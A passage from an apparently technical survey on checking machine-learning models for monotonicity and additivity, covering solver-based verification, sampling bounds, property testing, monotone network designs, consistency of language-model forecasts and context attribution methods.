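Some networks probably stay hard to check after a little noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on exact coincidences between weights. Soltanalian studied this for a related question, whether a network's output ever exceeds a threshold. He started from formulas that either can be satisfied completely or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false whatever values the variables take, which gives the correct answer a margin that grows with the formula. He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, in networks whose weights lay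 between −1 and 1. The noise left the correct answer unchanged with a probability above 99.96%. Therefore, no exact method is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check.

Wurm cites this as showing that the problem remains hard after random changes to the weights. But the starting networks still come from formulas, and Soltanalian points out that his theorem doesn't predict how long a solver takes on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs, few ReLUs that can switch, or a special design. Wurm and Soltanalian both disclose that they used language models to help develop their arguments, but the monotonicity argument is short enough for a reader to check in full.

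Transformers are also difficult because an attention head multiplies one computed quantity by another, which makes its constraints nonlinear. Wurm shows that smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid also move the monotonicity problem from linear arithmetic into a class that is probably harder. Solvers still handle only networks much smaller than a language model.

### Searching for a counterexample

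A counterexample is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. For monotonicity, it is a pair of inputs that differ in only one variable and whose outputs change in the wrong direction. The earlier example, in which f drops from 3 to 2.5 at x₁ = 1.5, gives such a pair. Anyone can confirm it by running the model twice, whether the analyst found the pair by following slopes, guessing or asking another model for suggestions.

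An analyst can use a solver even on a model whose weights are secret. *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) runs the secret model on random inputs and trains a stand-in, either a decision tree or a small neural network, to imitate its predictions. A solver then looks for counterexamples in the stand-in. The method runs each one through the real model, keeps those that are counterexamples there too, and uses the rest, which are mistakes in the imitation, to retrain the stand-in. If the solver proves that the stand-in has no counterexamples, the real model may still have some. The method is still worth running on models with a supposed guarantee, since Sharma and colleagues report that earlier tests had found non-monotonic predictions in supposedly monotone classifiers.

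The function h shows how little evidence a failed search can provide. Suppose the formula has 20 letters and only one choice satisfies it. Then q is positive only where all 20 inputs round to that choice, which is less than a millionth of the possible inputs. Everywhere else h is zero, so following its slope doesn't help find that region. An analyst can make a failed search more informative by first running the same search on a similar model with a planted violation. If the search misses the planted violation, its failure on the real model is very weak evidence that it has no violations.

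A counterexample found by searching doesn't show how common violations are, because the search was designed to find one. If the claim allows exceptions in 1% of cases, a single counterexample doesn't refute it.

### What a random sample can rule out

If a property fails on a share p of all pairs of inputs, the probability that N independent random pairs include no violation is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. An analyst who sees no violation in N pairs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3/N, which is 0.1% for 3,000 pairs.

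Sampling can easily miss rarer violations. If the rate is one in a million, a sample of 3,000 pairs has a 0.3% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would take about 3 million pairs. A system that handles ten million cases a day could encounter about ten such violations daily.

The mortgage claim at the end of the previous section allows the margin to drop by more than 0.1 in at most 1% of cases. To support it with 95% confidence, an analyst needs 299 pairs with no such drop, or 473 with at most one. The analyst should choose between these plans in advance, because adding pairs until the result looks good makes a bad model more likely to pass.

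The pairs must also be independent. The 19 comparisons from one application share the same name, income and loan details, so an unusual application might cause several drops at once. The simplest fix is to draw a new application for every pair and pick one of its 19 comparisons at random, in which case the first plan takes 598 model runs. Like any violation rate, the result holds only for the distribution the analyst drew from.

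### Property testing

A low violation rate among pairs doesn't directly measure how close the whole function is to having the property. *Property testing* is the branch of computer science that studies this question. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A function is *ε-far* from monotone if every monotone function differs from it on at least a share ε of all inputs. A *tester* runs the function on some inputs, then accepts or rejects it. It must accept any monotone function, and reject any ε-far one, with probability at least 2/3. For functions between these two cases, either answer is allowed. Repeating the test makes errors less likely.

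The simplest tester is for functions of n on-off inputs, such as the masked-input function of n passages. It picks a random setting of the inputs, flips one input and compares the two outputs. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (Naik, 2026) uses the fact that if at least a share ε of a yes-or-no function's outputs must change to make it monotone, then at least a share ε/n of these pairs violate monotonicity. If 3,000 random pairs for 20 passages include no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1%, so changing at most 20 × 0.1% = 2% of the function's outputs would make it monotone. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 6,000 pairs. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) proves that the same kind of test works for numerical outputs, such as a margin, and for Lipschitz bounds.

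Testers for other properties need different numbers of queries. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026) gives the number for testing whether a function is a *junta*, meaning that it depends on at most k of its inputs. *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) covers monotonicity for functions with continuous inputs and a known Lipschitz bound K. In that setting, the tester measures slopes, and the distance between functions is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. The table leaves out constant factors and some logarithms.

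| Property | Inputs | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, yes-or-no output | n on-off inputs | √n/ε² | Naik |
| Monotone, numerical output | n inputs with r values each | (n log r)/ε | Chakrabarty and Seshadhri |
| Monotone, with Lipschitz bound K | n numbers from 0 to 1 | √n K²/ε² | *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* |
| Lipschitz, numerical output | n inputs with r values each | (n log r)/ε | Chakrabarty and Seshadhri |
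| Depends on at most k inputs | n on-off inputs | k log k + k/ε | *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* |

The first row improves on the simple tester, for a fixed ε, by comparing settings that differ in many inputs. Little further improvement is possible, because Chen and colleagues prove that no tester can do much better than √n. The last row doesn't contain n, a feature that *Junta correlation is testable* (2019) calls crucial. A tester can change a large group of inputs at once, and if the output repeatedly stays the same, that is evidence that the whole group doesn't matter.

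No row contains the number of parameters in the model, because the testers use only inputs and outputs and can't distinguish two models that compute the same function. Each query takes more compute on a larger model, but the tester doesn't need more queries. A solver, in contrast, needs constraints for every ReLU.

In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) study testers that read a network's weights instead of running it. For simple ReLU networks with binary inputs, these testers can check whether the output is nearly constant by reading a number of weights that doesn't grow with the network. But they treat a network as far from a property only if an analyst would have to change a large share of its weights to get close to a function that has the property. A network can therefore pass even though the function it currently computes doesn't have the property.

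The query counts also assume that the analyst can choose the inputs. Naik reports that testing monotonicity from only a log of random inputs and their outputs takes about 2 to the power √n/ε examples. It takes this many because a log seldom contains two inputs that the analyst can compare. With 20 on-off inputs, only about 0.6% of random pairs of settings can be compared, meaning that one setting is at least as high as the other in every input. Even a long record of a bank's past decisions is therefore weak evidence of monotonicity.

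A standard tester may also reject a function that is extremely close to monotone. This limitation matters more than the previous one for trained models, which seldom have a property exactly. A *tolerant* tester must accept functions that are close enough, which can take far more queries. For dependence on k inputs, *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* reports that a tolerant tester that fixes all its queries in advance needs about 2 to the power √k of them. The best known tester that chooses each query using earlier answers makes about 2 to the power ∛k, and nobody knows whether that many are necessary. For Lipschitz continuity, *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) gives the first non-trivial tolerant tester, and its query count grows faster than any fixed power of the number of inputs. An analyst can avoid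 these extra queries by stating the claim as a rate of violations among random pairs, as the mortgage claim does, because a plain sample is enough to estimate that rate.

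## Checking monotonicity

A model can violate monotonicity even if its training data are monotone. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) shows this with five loan decisions in which a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree that reproduces all five decisions predicts a high loan for a childless applicant with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan if the contract length is 10.

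Small neural networks often violate monotonicity. Sivaraman and colleagues picked the most accurate ReLU network they could find for each of four standard datasets, then used a solver to search for a counterexample starting from each data point. Up to half of the points in the fuel-economy data had one, and the highest share across the four datasets was 98%. A point counts if any change to the chosen input, however large, moves the output in the wrong direction, so the violation rate among random pairs can be much lower.

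### Small networks

Searching for a counterexample pair takes two copies of the network and can be slow. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, get by with one copy because they look at slopes. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs computes

f(x) = a₁ReLU(u₁) + … + aₙReLU(uₙ)

where each u is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. A ReLU that is off adds nothing to the slope, and one that is on adds its a times its weight on the chosen input. The slope is therefore a sum of fixed numbers with a switch on each, and a solver can look for its smallest value over the permitted inputs. If that value is zero or more, the network is monotone. For the small network g = 2x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the slope in x₂ is 1 when the ReLU is off and 0 when it is on, so two cases settle what took four with pairs.

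Any lower bound of at least zero proves monotonicity, so the solver doesn't have to find the exact minimum either. This helps with larger networks, because Liu and colleagues consider exact answers impractical at around 1,000 switches.

They also use the check during training. At each step they draw 1,024 random inputs and add a penalty for any negative slopes there. When training ends they run the solver, and if the network fails, they raise the penalty and retrain until it passes. The penalty alone doesn't prove the network is monotonic, because slopes can be negative between the sampled inputs. The original penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they adjusted the penalty with a small constant.

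For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check each block of two layers separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network, but a network can be monotone even if some of its blocks fail the check. For example, two blocks that each compute −x are both decreasing, but together they return x. To avoid this problem, they train every block to be monotone.

Plotting the output against one input at a time is much cheaper than any of this, and it can mislead. Liu and colleagues found an example in COMPAS, a dataset on the risk that US defendants reoffend. Starting from one defendant, the output rose with each of the four inputs that should raise it, yet lowering several of them together raised the output too. A function with the same problem is

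f(x₁, x₂) = 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

The function f equals 2 at (1, 1), and lowering either input to 0 reduces it to 1, so both plots through that point show f increasing. But f(0, 0) is 3, so f falls from 3 to 1 along the edges from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which neither plot covers.

Sivaraman and colleagues correct violations without retraining the network, by adjusting its output each time someone uses it. If any lower value of the chosen input gives a higher output, the solver finds the highest such output and the system returns that instead. For example, if f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and x₁ = 1.5, the output falls from 3 to 2.5 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1, but the corrected output stays at 3. With several monotone inputs, the solver has to search them jointly, because correcting each one separately can leave violations.

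This *envelope* is monotone by construction. It added a few seconds per prediction and barely changed accuracy. The mean squared error on fuel economy was 9.33 without it and between 9.19 and 9.63 with it, depending on which inputs had to be monotone. The underlying network still has all its original violations, so the corrected system passing a monotonicity check is not evidence about what the network learned.

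All of these methods need the model's weights. Sharma and Wehrheim tested for monotonicity without them, using a decision tree as a stand-in for the model. Retraining the tree is slow, so they asked the solver for many different counterexamples before each retraining. In their tests on 90 models, this could find more violations than random testing, and find them faster. MLCHECK later extended the stand-in method to other properties.

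### Pairwise monotonicity in credit models

A lender also expects some inputs to count for more than others. For example, a payment 90 days late should count for more than one 30 days late. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this *pairwise monotonicity*. In the strong version, adding a given amount to the more serious input always raises the output at least as much as adding it to the less serious one. The weak version requires this only when the two inputs start at the same value.

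Chen and Ye trained an additive network on a public credit dataset and made it satisfy ordinary monotonicity and the weak pairwise version. These are its contributions to the predicted risk of default:

| Number of late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days late | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 or more days late | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The values rise along every row and down every column. Suppose two applicants each have one payment over 90 days late and one 60–89 days late. The first has a further payment 30–59 days late, for a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. The second applicant's further payment is 60–89 days late, which gives 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. The second record is worse, but the model gives it the lower risk. The first applicant could improve their credit score by waiting another month to pay.

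This happens because a second payment 60–89 days late adds only 0.3, while a first payment 30–59 days late adds 0.8. In an additive model, strong pairwise monotonicity requires the flattest part of the serious curve to be at least as steep as the steepest part of the mild one. If the serious curve is flat at any point, the mild one has to be flat everywhere. Effects often level off, so Chen and Ye gave up additivity for these three inputs and fitted a joint term, which scores the two applicants 3.1 and 3.2, in the right order.

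The problem was not visible in the overall error rates, which were 6.6% for the additive model and 6.5% for the joint one. The error rates were also similar on the COMPAS data, yet the additive model gave a higher risk score for one felony plus one misdemeanour (0.50) than for two felonies (0.37).

Chen and Ye raise their penalties until the violations disappear at the points of a grid, but acknowledge that they have no certificate for inputs between those points. With at most two late payments of each kind, a table of 27 entries covers every case. For continuous inputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs, the difference between two slopes is again a sum of fixed numbers, each switched on or off by a ReLU, so Liu and colleagues' solver could bound it as well.

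### Forecasts by language models

Deadlines give an order to prompts. If something happens by the end of 2027, it has also happened by the end of 2028, so a forecaster's probability for the later date must not be lower. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied the same rule to forecasts of running totals. An analyst can run the check on any language model as follows:

1. Choose an event that stays true once it has happened, and ask whether it will happen *by* each date. "Will this person be in office on that date?" doesn't qualify.
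2. Write the question for several deadlines and change nothing except the date.
3. Ask each version many times, in separate conversations, and average the answers.
4. Flag a pair if the average for the earlier date is higher by more than the chosen tolerance plus two standard errors of the difference.
5. Ask the flagged questions again, with fresh queries and in a second wording.

Each question is asked repeatedly because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose their standard deviation is 5 percentage points and their true averages are in the right order, 40% for the earlier date and 42% for the later one. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a single answer to each question gives the wrong order about 39% of the time. Averaging 50 answers to each reduces this to about 2%. Step 5 matters when there are many pairs. With no tolerance, step 4 flags by chance about 23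 of 1,000 pairs whose true averages are equal, and a second round with the same threshold usually leaves one or none.

The violation rate for single answers is also worth knowing, because a user who asks each question once gets the noise too. An analyst should report this rate separately because it is a different claim.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also vary whether they ask related questions in separate chats or in a single chat. They use questions such as "Will this film get 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes?", where the probability must not rise as the threshold rises. Passing in a single chat is the weaker result, because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can make later ones consistent with them.

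According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), incoherence between separately asked questions is "the rule rather than the exception", because nothing connects the answers. The amount of incoherence varies widely between models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. Some ranges contain others, so the answers should obey monotonicity, among other rules. Like Paleka and colleagues, they score the answers by the guaranteed betting profit, here per unit staked. They show that this profit equals the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε can make the whole set consistent.

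The score also limits how badly two nested events can be out of order. If each probability is within ε of a consistent one, the smaller event's probability can exceed the larger's by at most 2ε. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average score of about 0.002, so its worst misordering averaged no more than about 0.4 percentage points. Its score still reached 0.001 or more on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so making its probabilities consistent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 points on average. Rounding can't explain either average, since the models gave four decimal places and rounding would add at most 0.00005 to the score.

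A model can get a bad score without violating monotonicity. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.7% to the combined range. Each range is less likely than the combined range, so monotonicity holds, but the two probabilities add up to only 78.3%.

For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar ran every prompt five times and averaged the five scores, so noise counts as incoherence. They also tried averaging the answers before computing the score. The resulting score is never worse than the average of the separate scores, because an average of consistent forecasts is itself consistent. Any incoherence that remains after averaging many answers is systematic. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the score tenfold, which is a good reason to use more than one wording.

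Fixing a violation is easier than finding out which answer was wrong. Suppose a model gives 50% to one event and 40% to a second event that the first implies. Setting both to 45% removes the violation, but if one of the original forecasts was right, the change makes it less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* proposes going back to the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast instead.

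A model can give perfectly ordered forecasts without storing numbers internally as a quantity that rises with them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers using periodic internal readings, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A reading with period 10 might follow cos(2πn/10), which falls from 1 at n = 0 to −1 at n = 5 and returns to 1 at n = 10. That reading would fail a test for monotonicity, although several readings with different periods can together identify the sum. Changing these readings changed the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, so the model does use them. But Feucht and colleagues had to scale the change up by a factor of 10, which suggests that other parts of the model matter too. Their experiments also don't rule out a monotone internal scale for other tasks.

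### Building monotonicity in

An engineer can also build a network that is guaranteed to be monotonic. If all of a unit's weights are zero or positive, raising an input can't lower the weighted sum. If the activation function also never decreases, raising an input can't lower the unit's output. Stacking such layers preserves monotonicity, because if raising x never lowers h(x), and raising h never lowers k(h), then raising x never lowers k(h(x)). The same argument applies to any number of layers.

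To keep the weights positive during training, the software stores an unrestricted number v for each weight and uses eᵛ as the weight. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) does this only from a chosen hidden layer onwards, so the output is guaranteed to be monotonic only in that layer's units, and an analyst still has to work out what those units respond to. In a model of who earns more than $50,000, one unit had mostly never-married women at one end of its range and married men at the other.

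The construction excludes many monotone functions. For example, the network g is monotone although its ReLU has an output weight of −1. Liu and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so these networks cannot learn the late-payment curves above. Activation functions that level off avoid this restriction.

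Cooper and colleagues built monotone layers into T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. If a matrix A computes an activation h's readings along their chosen directions, each feed-forward layer becomes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

where g is now a small network with non-negative weights, and A⁺ is a matrix chosen so that AA⁺ is the identity. Multiplying by A gives the new readings, Ah + g(Ah). Neither term can fall when the old readings rise, so the layer preserves the order.

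The whole model is not monotone, and Cooper and colleagues don't claim that it is. The attention and normalisation steps between the monotone layers are unconstrained, and a sequence of steps is guaranteed to preserve order only if every step does. The guarantee also applies only to activations that are already in order. If a prompt about severe side effects gets a lower reading than one about mild side effects on even one direction, the guarantee doesn't cover that pair.

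On 100 test examples, attacks succeeded 69% of the time against the original model, 63% against a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way and 19% against the monotone version. The fair comparison is between 63% and 19%, since both of those models had the extra training. Summary quality dropped slightly, with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, falling from 25.0 to 24.2 on one news dataset and from 13.3 to 12.9 on another.

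Cooper and colleagues report no test of order preservation. They measure training loss, summary quality and attacks, but never compare the model's responses to a weaker and a stronger prompt. It's also unclear whether monotonicity produced the gain, although they say they isolated it as the cause. Their new layers differ from ordinary layers in more than the sign of their weights, because they act only through the chosen directions and start out doing almost nothing. A control with the same layers but unrestricted weights would show whether the gain came from monotonicity or from these other differences.

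Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, guarantee monotonicity at the output instead. Their main task is to choose one of eight words or phrases, from "none" to "all", for a statement such as "15 of 20 students passed". A small network extracts a number between 0 and 1 from the language model's last activation, and the system picks the word or phrase whose centre is nearest. Raising the number can therefore move the answer up the list but never down. If neighbouring centres are at 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the answer changes at 0.65.

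That makes the step from number to word monotone, and a test on a grid of up to a million numbers found no violations. The step from text to number can still break monotonicity, because the model can extract a smaller number from a sentence that describes a larger share. On 200 pairs of ordinary sentences, the new output put 3.6% in the wrong order, against 9.1% for a normally fine-tuned classifier, averaged over 21 training runs. The error rate fell from 21.0% to 5.5% for sentences about public health, but only from 1.2% to 1.0% for sport. The system also keeps an ordinary classifier alongside the monotone output, which still misorders 10.8% of the pairs in the main test set, so users need to know which output they are getting.

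A model that answers "some" to everything never violates monotonicity, so a low violation rate can come from uninformative answers. In 6 of the 21 runs, the extracted number got stuck near one end of its range, which Zhang and Alanwar fixed by changing the training. A version with only the monotone output was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On 40 sentences with phrases like "vast majority" in place of figures, the monotone output scored 15.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It scored 73.3% when Zhang and Alanwar supplied the correct proportion directly, so most of the errors arise when the model turns the sentence into a number, before the monotone part.

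## Checking additivity

The function f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ isn't additive, but the additive function ¼ + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is within ¼ of it whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. Trained models are rarely exactly additive, so an analyst learns more by measuring how much of the output an additive function can reproduce than by testing whether the model is additive.

### Splitting a function into terms

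The *functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all of them together. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Additive Decomposition*, a set of lecture slides, builds the terms from averages:

1. The constant is the average output.
2. The term for one input is the average output at each of its values, minus the constant.
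3. The term for a pair is the average output at each combination of their values, minus the constant and the two single-input terms.

Larger groups follow the same pattern. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result for f is

f = 1.25 + 1.5(x₁ − ½) + 0.5(x₂ − ½) − (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The first three terms add up to ¼ + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the additive function above. When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The variances here are 27/144 for x₁, 3/144 for x₂ and 1/144 for the pair. Dividing each by the total gives the term's *Sobol index*, which is 87% for x₁, 10% for x₂ and 3% for the pair. The single-input terms together account for 97% of the variance. This share is the measure of additivity, and it equals the R² of the best additive approximation.

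The share depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, the share falls to 91%, because the interaction is strongest at the corners.

A function of 81 inputs has 3,240 pair terms, so analysts usually stop at single inputs or pairs. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) estimated the terms from a model's inputs and outputs alone. For neural networks and boosted trees trained on census incomes and on superconductors, single-input terms reproduced between 86% and 94% of the variation in the model's output. For bicycle rentals, single-input and pair terms together reproduced 91% and 92%. Such figures can understate additivity. On California house prices, single-input terms reproduced only 94% of the variation in the output of a network built to be additive, so the other 6% must be estimation error.

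### Cheaper tests

An analyst can test whether one input interacts with any others by extending the mixed difference to whole rows of data. The analyst takes two random rows, swaps their values of x₁ to make two new rows, and runs the model on all four. The difference is the sum of the outputs for the original rows minus the sum for the new ones. It is always zero if x₁ affects the output only through its own term. If the inputs are independent, the average square of this difference is four times the variance of all interactions that involve x₁. For f, it is 4/144. Five hundred pairs of rows take 2,000 model runs, however many inputs the model has.

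Friedman's *H statistic*, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measures the interaction between two particular inputs. It uses *partial dependence*: the analyst sets the chosen inputs to fixed values in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the outputs. Let F₁, F₂ and F₁₂ be the partial dependence on x₁, on x₂ and on both, each shifted to have an average of zero. Then

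H² = Σ(F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / ΣF₁₂²

where the sums run over the data. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that no sum of separate effects captures. For f it is 1/31, so H is 0.18. Papers differ in whether they report H or H². *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, uses H, and the strongest pair in its example scores 0.535, which corresponds to 29% of the joint effect.

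The division causes trouble when a model hardly uses either input, because both sums are then close to zero and their ratio can be almost anything. Two simulations show this with data from the formula

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

in which only x₁ and x₂ interact and five further inputs do nothing. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) fitted boosted trees to such data, and H ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs first. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), H did find the true interaction in a random forest, but it also flagged several false ones. That paper leaves out the division. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* suggests dividing by the variation of the model's whole output instead, which keeps negligible interactions small.

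These interactions are absent from the formula, but the trained model may contain them in tiny amounts because it also learned from the noise. An analyst who wants to understand the model should check how large they are.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that there is no known threshold for a high value of H. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* gets a reference range by repeatedly retraining the model on artificial data generated without interactions and computing H each time. This is practical for small models, but it tests whether the interaction exists in the process that produced the data, rather than in the trained model.

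### Correlated inputs

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the data. Then x₁x₂ = x₁², and f equals 3x₁ − x₁² on every row. That function is additive, so we can't tell from any amount of such data whether the model has an interaction. The two formulas disagree only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

An analyst can still run the model on those inputs, and partial dependence does so automatically. But if the inputs are, say, the floor area and number of rooms of a house, many combinations will be absurd, and the model's predictions for them are guesswork. *Visualizing Variable Importance* found a moderate false interaction between x₄ and x₅ when they were correlated, even without the division.

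Averaging only over realistic combinations can also mislead, because it can give an additive function an interaction term. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) applies the usual method to a linear function of two normally distributed inputs with averages of zero. If the function is x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.5, a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂, so the average output at a given x₁ is 1.5x₁. Likewise, the term for x₂ is 1.5x₂. For the terms to add up to the original function, the pair term has to be −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

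Hooker's 2007 remedy, which Ferrere and colleagues build on, requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. The pair term −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ breaks this rule because it is correlated with x₁. The only decomposition that obeys the rule has the terms x₁ and x₂ and, correctly, no interaction. Ferrere and colleagues need every combination of inputs within the permitted ranges to have some probability, which excludes the case where x₁ always equals x₂.

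The terms for x₁ and x₂ can still be correlated under this rule, so the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each. An analyst can avoid this problem by fitting the best additive function to the model's outputs on realistic data and reporting its R².

### Reading an additive model

Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It calculated the log-odds of death by adding terms for single inputs and a few terms for pairs of inputs. The term for asthma was negative, so the model gave a patient with asthma a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at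 home would have put these patients in danger.

The doctors could see the problem because asthma had its own term, and they could correct that term without changing the others. Explaining the pattern still required someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. If another input is closely correlated with asthma, deleting the asthma term may leave part of the pattern in place.

### Words that are kept or masked

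In a masked-input function, the analyst chooses the inputs and can make them independent by tossing a coin for each word. The functional ANOVA then becomes the *Fourier expansion*. As Butler and colleagues define it, every set of words has one coefficient, and the output for any masking is found by adding or subtracting each coefficient. A single word's coefficient is added when the word is masked and subtracted when it is kept. A pair's coefficient is added when both words are masked or both are kept, and subtracted otherwise.

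Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review, and the analyst masks only the words "not" and "good":

| Words kept | Output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | −1 | −2 |
| "good" | 3 | 2 |
| Both | −2 | −1 |

To find a coefficient, the analyst gives the four outputs the signs for that set of words and takes the average:

- "not": (0 + 1 + 3 + 2)/4 = 1.5
- "good": (0 − 1 − 3 + 2)/4 = −0.5
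- the pair: (0 + 1 − 3 − 2)/4 = −1

The constant is the plain average, which is 0. The squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance, 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5. The single-word terms contribute 2.5 of this, so the best additive approximation explains 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the variance.

In the additive account, "good" always raises the score by 1. It actually raises the score by 3 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, so the additive account gets the direction of the effect of "good" wrong in the phrase the reviewer wrote.

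This can easily happen in longer texts, because R² gives every masking equal weight. In a 20-word text, only 211 of the 1,048,576 maskings hide two words or fewer, so a high R² mostly describes the model's behaviour on text with about half the words missing.

### Linear stand-ins for language models

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use additive approximations to find which sentences in a document led a language model to its answer. They remove about half of the sentences at random, compute the probability that the model would still give its original answer, and repeat this at least 32 times. They then use LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero, to fit a linear function that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sentences are present. They predict log-odds instead of probabilities because a linear function can produce values below 0 or above 1. *Learning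 to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered most, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Running the model 32 times was enough for an accurate fit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method more widely on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They ranked random removals by predicted effect and compared this with the ranking by actual effect. The two rankings agreed well for both models tested, and more closely than when the predictions came from methods based on attention or gradients.

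A good ranking is weaker evidence of additivity than a high R². For "not" and "good", the additive predictions have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the true outputs, even though they get the effect of "good" backwards. But ranking is often enough in practice. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in a text, the linear fit gave it the highest score of all the sentences more than 95% of the time.

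*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) objects that these fits need hundreds of model runs for each answer and can miss nonlinear effects. The results with 32 runs weaken the first objection, but the second has more support. When Butler and colleagues measured R² on maskings they hadn't used for fitting, the linear fit stopped improving as they added runs, while methods that include interactions kept improving. More runs would have reduced any error caused by too little data, so the remaining error probably comes from interactions.

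They also report that SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, can have an R² below zero on this test, which is worse than always predicting the average. SHAP scores aren't chosen to minimise the error over random maskings. To measure additivity, an analyst should therefore fit a linear function directly, because poor predictions from SHAP scores don't show that the model has strong interactions.

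Negation is an obvious source of interactions between words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the two words are positive only in combination. Masking "never" alone changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

Redundant passages also break additivity. Suppose two passages contain the same answer, and the log-odds of this answer are 4 if the text includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing either passage alone from the full text has no effect, so a test that removes one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear fit gives each passage an effect of 2 and explains two thirds of the variance. With n copies, the fit explains only n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance, which is 43% for three copies and 16% for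 five.

This is probably common, since a search engine that retrieves documents for one question tends to find the same facts several times. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) criticises a linear version of SHAP for this reason. Kang and colleagues found redundancy in a model that describes pictures, where parts of a dog had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

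An analyst can catch both kinds of failure by computing the mixed difference for every pair among the passages with the largest coefficients, keeping the rest of the text in place. Ten passages form 45 pairs and require 56 runs: one with the full text, ten with one passage missing and 45 with two missing. This test detects two passages that are fully redundant with each other, even if removing either one alone has no effect, but it misses three copies of the same passage because removing two still leaves one.

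### Sums of contributions to a logit

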